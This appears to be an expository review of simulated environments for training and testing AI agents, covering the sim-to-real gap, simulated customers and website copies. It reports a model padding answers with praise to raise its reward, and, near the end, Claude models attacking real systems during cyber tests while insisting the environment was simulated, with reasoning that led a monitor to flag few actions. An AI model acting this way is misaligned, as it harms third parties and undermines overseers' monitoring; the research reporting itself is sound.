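During training, the model learned to add praise to its responses, such as a statement that an operation had finished with every field correct, which raised its grades without improving its predictions. Zuo and colleagues countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed checks that such praise can't influence.

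### Training agents in the simulator

Zuo and colleagues then used Qwen-AgentWorld to train other agents, which they tested with real tools. The table shows scores for a 35-billion-parameter agent on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without special instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with special instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

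Without special instructions, the simulator gave no clear benefit. Zuo and colleagues think it had too little information to respond faithfully. The special instructions described the hidden state, including database contents and permissions, using recordings of real tool use. They also told the simulator to introduce difficulties, for example by returning an error or only part of a result. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate responses and how much from harder practice.

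The web-search simulator instead used only fictional information. It drew on 1,000 invented worlds, each with a database of several hundred made-up facts, and was instructed to reveal only part of an answer in each list of search results. Training in this simulation raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, from 34.0% to 50.3%. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps, 60, scored 45.6%.

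The agent trained on simulated search results went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to opening 4, while the agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough to answer the question. The extra reading seems to have helped on WideSearch, but it might just waste time on simpler questions.

### Is a plausible response enough?

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) argues that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce the real world, and that "reasonable and consistent" responses are enough for learning to use tools. In the paper's example, a weather tool returns light rain and 52 °F for Seattle. An agent can learn to choose this tool, give it the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, even if the reported weather is wrong.

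In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, invented the tasks, played the user, made up the tool responses and graded the results. Zhang and colleagues warn that Gecko's simulated tool responses can differ from real ones when a tool depends on a hidden database, the exact state of a running system or fast-changing data, as with airline reservations.

The two claims are partly about different uses, since an invented flight can help train a model but is no use to a customer who needs to travel. Still, the claim about training can be tested on benchmarks with working tools. Tang and colleagues trained both the raw version of Qwen3-8B, or base model, and the finished version, which had already learned to use tools. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

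| Agent | BFCL, single-turn | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.4% | 0.0% | 20 of 278 |
| Base model after training | 83.9% | 7.9% | 29 of 278 |
| Finished model | 87.8% | 39.9% | 79 of 278 |
| Finished model after training | 89.7% | 46.4% | 85 of 278 |

The base model's single-turn score rose greatly, so simulated responses can teach an agent how to make a tool call. Much of that gain probably came from learning the format, and it only brought the base model to about where the finished model started. The finished model's 6.5-point gain on multi-turn tasks is larger than chance would usually produce, but it comes from a single training run. The gain of six tasks out of 278 on τ²-bench could well be chance.

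Most of the tools in that training were stateless, so one call didn't affect the next. Tang and colleagues also trained the base model with stateful tools, but its multi-turn score rose only to 1.0%, compared with 7.9%. They had far fewer stateful tools, which may explain some of the difference. But when another language model graded the simulated responses, it gave the stateful tools 4.8 out of 5 and the ordinary tools 3.8. The more convincing simulation produced the weaker agent, so plausibility is a poor predictor of what an agent will learn.

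Evidence on whether a better simulator helps is mixed. When Tang and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter simulator with a general-purpose model about 50 times larger, the finished agent's multi-turn score was 41.3% instead of 46.4%. Zuo and colleagues found that a better simulator did help when they trained an agent for everyday computer tasks. Using Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator raised the agent's score on one benchmark from 47.9% to 55.0%, while using a general-purpose Qwen model left it at 47.8%. The two results may be compatible, because size alone doesn't make a model a good simulator.

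A comparison with environments written as code is also inconclusive. When Tang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, EnvScaler, a method that uses such environments, did better than invented responses on four of six measures. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, their paper gives two incompatible scores for EnvScaler on retail tasks, 42.1% and 4.4%.

The web-search experiment is the best evidence for Tang's side. Search was the setting Qwen-AgentWorld predicted least accurately, yet an agent trained on entirely fictional results improved on the real web. The simulated results didn't need to be true, because the agent was learning to keep searching until its answer was complete. But each fictional world had a database behind it, so its facts stayed the same from one search to the next.

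The best evidence that simulated feedback benefits from true records comes from Gecko's mixed mode, where the agent was preparing for one particular customer and true records roughly tripled the gain. Even so, many of the mistakes that rehearsal fixed could be corrected without outside facts. Among 28 multi-step tasks that GATS, the rehearsal method, turned from failures into successes, 16 had involved an incomplete plan and 12 had involved wrong arguments, with some tasks in both groups.

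On this evidence, plausible responses are enough to teach an agent how to call a tool and how to persist. They can also help in training for tasks where each action changes the state the next one acts on. Scores rose on two benchmarks of this kind, MCPMark and BFCL's multi-turn tasks, although the gain on MCPMark was large only with the special instructions, which described the hidden state. Invented responses help much less than true ones when the right action depends on a particular customer's record.

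### When the simulator makes the agent's mistake

A simulator can also be wrong in the same way as the agent. Zuo and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to set up a mailing list on a server running Postfix, a widely used mail program. Postfix was rejecting messages to the list because it didn't recognise the address. The agent assumed that Postfix routes a message before checking whether the recipient exists, and concluded that adding a delivery route would be enough. In fact, Postfix checks the recipient first, so it kept rejecting the messages.

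That server was real software in a sandbox. If the same language model had simulated it instead, the model would probably have relied on the same false assumption and reported a successful delivery after the new route was in place. That report would have reinforced the agent's mistake, and a second rehearsal would have done the same.

This is correlated error. It resembles asking a model to reread a question it has misread, but it is harder to notice because the confirmation looks like outside evidence. Both Gecko and the 8B simulator can make this error. Zhang and colleagues used the same model as agent, simulator and judge so that help from a stronger model couldn't explain their results. Tang and colleagues also did so when they trained the finished Qwen3-8B.

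None of these studies measured how often a simulator confirms a mistake because it shares the agent's false belief, but a few of their figures give a rough idea.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o checking tool calls by GPT-4o for errors of meaning | Missed 29% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, checking the same calls | Missed 31% |
| Gecko's judge assessing failed solutions by GPT-4o | Passed 12.5% |
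| Qwen agent predicting what a real command line would return | Wrong 30% of the time, or 22% after training as a simulator |

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-4.1-nano, but it was only two points better at finding GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o may tend to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, or these mistakes may be hard for any model to detect. The number of mistakes isn't reported, so the difference may be due to chance.

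The judge, however, passed the same share of failed solutions with real responses as with simulated ones, so the simulation doesn't seem to have hidden many additional failures. But the BFCL tasks in that test supply their data in advance, so the simulator had less to generate.

To measure correlated error directly, researchers could start with cases like the Postfix one, where a real environment contradicted the agent. They could replay each action in simulators built on the agent's model and on different models, and count how often each simulator wrongly reported success. If the rate were higher for simulators built on the agent's model, the difference would be the correlated part of the error.

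For now, the safest feedback comes from sources that don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Gecko's fixed rules caught every malformed call in its tests, whichever model was helping, and its mixed mode takes facts from a database. Running the real Postfix mail server in a sandbox exposed an agent's false assumption about mail delivery, although the agent kept trying other routes until it ran out of time.

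## How far a simulated result holds in the real environment

An agent that completes 90% of its bookings with a simulated airline may do much better or worse with a real one. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, where developers train a robot in a physics engine and then test it in the physical world. If we know how much the simulator's responses differ from the real ones, we can use a short argument to put an upper bound on the gap.

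### A bound on the gap

Real environments are partly random, so the comparison is between probabilities. The total variation distance between two sources of responses is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a real airline's system times out on 1% of calls and otherwise replies exactly like a simulator that never times out, the distance is 1%.

Let the distance be at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before, and let the same rule judge success from the record of actions and responses. Now imagine running one agent in both environments side by side, with the same random choices of words. One can pair the two sets of random responses so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they match, the agent reads the same text and takes the same action, so the next step starts from the same point. The chance that all *H* responses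 match is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and two runs that match throughout get the same verdict. The two success rates can therefore differ by at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

| Steps (*H*) | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 9.6 points | 40.1 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 39.5 points | 92.3 points |
| 200 | 18.1 points | 86.6 points | over 99.9 points |

In the airline example, the gap between simulated and real success can be as large as the bound allows. If an agent makes 50 calls and a single timeout ruins the task, an agent that always succeeds in the simulator succeeds only 60.5% of the time in the real environment. An agent that can safely retry would do almost equally well in both, so the bound describes the worst case.

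This is a simple relative of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved for reinforcement learning in the late 1990s. Their lemma concerns total reward, rather than a single success or failure, in environments with finitely many states. If a model of such an environment has nearly the right probabilities and rewards, every policy, or rule for choosing actions, gets nearly the same total reward in the model as in the real environment.

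When developers use a simulator to choose between agents, the limit on its error must hold for every agent they compare. If no agent's success rate differs by more than *d* between the simulator and the real environment, the simulator can overrate the agent it ranks first by up to *d* and underrate the best agent by up to *d*. The chosen agent's real success rate is therefore at most 2*d* below the best agent's. Over 50 steps, this limit is 9.8 percentage points if the per-step error rate ε is 0.1%, but 79 points if ε is 1%, which guarantees very little.

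### Why ε is rarely known

To measure ε, testers would need the real environment's probabilities after every history the agent might produce. They can reset a simulator and repeat a step a thousand times, but they can't restore a real airline's booking system to an earlier state with the same seats on sale. Even if the responses were perfectly repeatable, testers would need about 3,000 comparisons without a mismatch to support an ε of 0.1%, according to the sampling rule for tests.

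The distance also counts differences in wording. If the simulator always returns "Your seat is booked" and the airline always returns "Booking confirmed", the distance is 100%, although an agent would probably treat the two alike. A tester can group responses by meaning, but then the bound holds only if the agent acts the same way on every response in a group. A tester also can't convert a realism grade, such as Qwen-AgentWorld's 58.7 out of 100, into a value of ε.

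Training can also make an old measurement of ε useless, because the measurement relies on recorded calls from earlier agents. Training leads the agent to try new actions, and it rewards those that exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as it rewards shortcuts that a test fails to detect.

The highest simulated score in a group of agents tends to overstate that agent's real performance, even if the simulator is unbiased. Suppose 100 candidate agents would all succeed 60% of the time in reality, and the simulator's errors shift each one's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the 100 simulated scores will average about 72.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

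The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares how well two robot skills transfer from simulation to reality. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and it then walked in reality without adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to transfer, because the simulator has to reproduce the forces and friction between hand and hammer. If these are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulator.

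Roboticists often respond by randomising properties of the simulator, such as friction, weight or lighting, from one run to the next, so that the robot can't rely on any particular value. This doesn't make ε smaller, since most of the random versions are wrong too. Randomising helps if the robot learns something that works in all of them and the real world falls within their range.

### Simulated customers and people

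For customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks of *τ-bench*, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They also had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Its success rate fell below 63.6% with four smaller models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the complex instructions.

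The simulated customers were more helpful than real people. In one retail task, the person typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, later admitted to being unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in polite full sentences and needed three. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

The bound can also be used to find the smallest ε that could produce a given gap. A gap of 14.2 points over eight customer turns requires an ε of at least 1.9%. The true distance must be far larger, because people and models hardly ever write the same sentence, but most of those differences don't change the outcome.

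Some of the gap may come from participants playing their roles badly. Real customers usually know what they want, but a participant who misreads the instructions can ask for the wrong item, and *τ-bench* then counts the result as the agent's failure. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out badly played conversations. In a sample that one of them checked by hand, 34 of the 36 conversations the filter had accepted were good, so careless participants probably explain only a small part of the gap.

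The bound also assumes that the same rule judges success in both settings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people playing customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check. They rated 33% of the conversations that passed as failures or only partial successes. They couldn't see the database, so some of their ratings may have been wrong. Even so, a simulator that predicted the database result perfectly could be a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied.

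Telling the simulator to be more difficult does not necessarily make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. Its score on their index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because it became more lifelike in some respects but overshot in others. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

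Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from *τ-bench* according to how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. They took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the same agent averaged 45.2%.

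When tasks were grouped by the agent's success rate with the simulated customer, that rate differed from its success rate with people by an average of 15.1 points, compared with about five points overall. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

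Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If a task's true simulated success rate is 20%, all five runs will fail about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true rate above zero. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could shift either figure considerably.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With people as customers, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so the gap between simulated and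 real results depends on who the customers are, even when the agent and simulator stay the same.

### Copied and live websites

For websites, a clean comparison would require giving one agent the same tasks on a copy and on the live site. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator, the best agent tested, succeeded on 61% of them, while developers had been reporting nearly 90% for recent agents on an older test, WebVoyager. This well-known drop is not a clean comparison because the scores come from different tests.

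Xue and colleagues built a simple program that searches Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Both tests use live websites, so the difference comes from the tasks and the grading. The researchers also found that WebVoyager's automatic grades often differed from human judgments.

Live websites are also unstable. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an earlier collection, 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in its experiments. Testing on a copy of a website avoids these blocks, so it better measures whether an agent can use the site. But it is a worse test of whether the agent would complete a user's task, because the user's agent would be blocked on the live site too.

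*WebHarbor* provides 153 website copies that coding agents built and volunteers checked. In a pilot of 26 copies, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. A coding agent can easily miss such faults if they lie outside the task it uses as a test. Reviewers therefore went through each site two or three times, for an hour or two each time.

Some copies also lack the disruptions found on real websites. *WebForge* (2026), which generates websites for testing agents, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that other controlled tests leave out. This resembles randomising a robot simulator. In both cases, developers can add only the disruptions they think of.

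Training on copies of websites can improve results on the live sites. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes replicas of four sites, including Apple's and GitHub's. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on recordings from these replicas and a small amount of data from other sites did better on the live versions than a model trained only on the data from other sites. The first model had more training data, which may explain some of the improvement. *WebHarbor* also found that a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on its copies was competitive with leading open-source agents on live websites.

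Other studies that report transfer did not test agents on the live web. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained agents on a web simulated by a model, then tested them in a real browser on pages generated for the test. Success rose by 20 to 27 points, depending on the skill, but by only 9 points on the harder tasks. The study's automated judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the attempts that failed a strict check of the submitted form. It still ranked the four versions of the agent in the right order, so a judge can help choose between agents even if its scores are too high.

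*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the gap between simulated and real environments is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided the copy has the same functions and changes state in the same way. That seems right, but the claim depends mostly on that condition. The "real" sites in its experiments were also sandboxed copies, where nobody else was shopping and nothing blocked the agent.

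### When a light is off

Whether a simulated success holds can depend on exactly what counts as success. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, sent the same commands to a smart-home simulator and to real lights in a home, and used a camera to check the lights. The simulator passed all 240 trials. The real home failed some of the checks:

| What had to be true | Failures in the real home |
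|---|---|
| The system has reported the command as complete | 240 of 240 |
| The software reports the right state for the light | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the light in the right state | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in the right state after everything settles | 0 of 240 |

The failures that the camera recorded all involved turning a light off, and they lasted less than a second. This hardly matters for a bedroom lamp, but an agent that checks too soon can conclude that its command has failed, or start the next step before the last one has taken effect. Those errors could matter more with a heater or a lock.

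Zhan and colleagues define the false clearance risk as the share of simulator passes that fail in reality. For the camera check, it was 42 of 240, or 17.5%. This measure is often more useful than ε because testers can measure it directly, without knowing the probability of every possible response. But each result applies only to the check, timing and home tested. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances on the checks that were possible there, but the cameras were too slow to test the sub-second failures.

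A second simulator didn't help, because its results matched the first's on every trial where both produced a result, including the trials that failed in the real home. This is the correlated error described in the previous section, but between two hand-written programs instead of two language models.

Zhan and colleagues could do this because they had paired trials, which are rare for some kinds of agent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that most results for robot agents that write code come from simulation alone. One exception is *RobotAgentBench* (2026), in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex averaged 34.2 on simulated tasks and 31.9 on matching real ones. The study used equal amounts of simulated and real training data, so the small difference doesn't show that training in simulation alone would be enough.

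### Does the gap explain uneven progress?

Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has advanced much faster in some fields than in others. Go has exact rules, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself and use the same skills against people. Programming languages also have exact rules, and a proof that Lean accepts is likely to satisfy mathematicians. But most office work involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doesn't share many people's expectation that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions by 2027 or 2028.

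The comparison of simulated customers with people supports part of this. The results differed by up to 14 points even for a short, scripted conversation about a return, and a negotiation or a lawsuit is much harder to simulate.

In Go, programming and formal mathematics, a computer can both reproduce the environment exactly and check the result. In legal work, it is easy to put a set of contracts into a sandbox but hard to write a program that decides whether the advice was good. Lee's examples don't show whether exact simulation or automatic checking explains the success in those fields. If checking is the main obstacle, better simulators would help less than he suggests, and better ways of grading work would help more.

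His account of programming may also be too simple. Python behaves the same way in training as in use, but METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The difference comes from what the maintainers wanted, which no interpreter can reproduce. Conversely, Qwen-AgentWorld's fictional search results improved an agent's performance on the real web, so some skills transfer even when the simulation doesn't closely resemble the real environment.

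### When the agent suspects a simulation

An agent may behave differently if it believes that its actions have no real effects. The bound already covers this, because an agent can only tell the two environments apart if their responses differ. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent runs in the simulator or the real environment, and the agent has to guess which. If the bound is *d*, even the best possible guesser is right with probability at most 1/2 + *d*/2. For a bound of 4.9 points, that is about 52%. If an agent guesses right 90% of the time, the bound must be at least 80 points, so its results in the simulator guarantee very little about how it will behave in the real environment.

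An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now thinks that explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its environment was simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped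 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference to the attacks, but a notice that access was forbidden sharply reduced them. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica, but stopped when it realised its mistake. So a false belief about being in a simulator explains at most part of what happened.

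Anthropic then built a simulated version of such a test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in 76% of those it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. It therefore suspected a simulation in at least 62% of all runs, not counting any harmless runs in which it did too. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

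The models in this experiment correctly suspected that their environment was simulated. Anthropic warns that this makes it hard to know how often they would act the same way on a real system. The automated auditor that ran the test was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Suspicion and harmful actions went together here, but a model might also behave better when it suspects a test, and the test would then make it look safer than it is.

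A model's stated beliefs can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about half. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, a safeguard that doesn't depend on what a model believes.

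### Narrowing the gap

The most direct method is to compare the simulator's logs with real ones. Zhan and colleagues used paired trials on some devices to predict where other approvals would fail. In a later test, in which a door sensor switched on a real lamp, their predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a table of each device's past delays beat their predictions. A simple record of how the real devices behave may therefore be more useful than a model of the gap between simulation and reality, at least while conditions stay the same.

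Logs cover only what somebody has already tried. An agent that later learns a new way to book flights will reach situations the logs don't contain, and the comparison has to start again. Logs can also leave out the important difference, as the software reports did when they didn't match what the camera recorded.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the ranking stays the same. This costs far less than testing everything with people, but the smaller set can miss some groups of customers, and Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that those groups may have quite different success rates.

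In a staged release, developers let a few real customers use the agent and add more only if the results are good. This method uses no simulator, so there is no ε to estimate, but early stages can easily miss rare problems. By the sampling rule for tests, developers need about 30,000 customers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one in 10,000. By then, the failure will have harmed about three people on average. Early customers may also be more patient or more skilled than later ones, and some harms, such as a wrongly cancelled insurance policy, may not be discovered for months.

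Testing with reversible actions in the real environment limits the damage from each mistake. An agent can book a real refundable ticket and cancel it, which tests the prices, permissions and delays that a mock airline leaves out. Gecko's mixed mode tests only part of this, because its reads are real but its writes are simulated. Even a reversible action can have side effects, because another traveller may want the seat while the agent is holding it.

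The actions that most need testing are often irreversible. Zhan and colleagues were concerned about a heater on a smart plug, but chose lights because a failure there is harmless. Using the lights to simulate the heater introduces another gap, because it assumes that the heater's plug switches and reports its state as the lights do.
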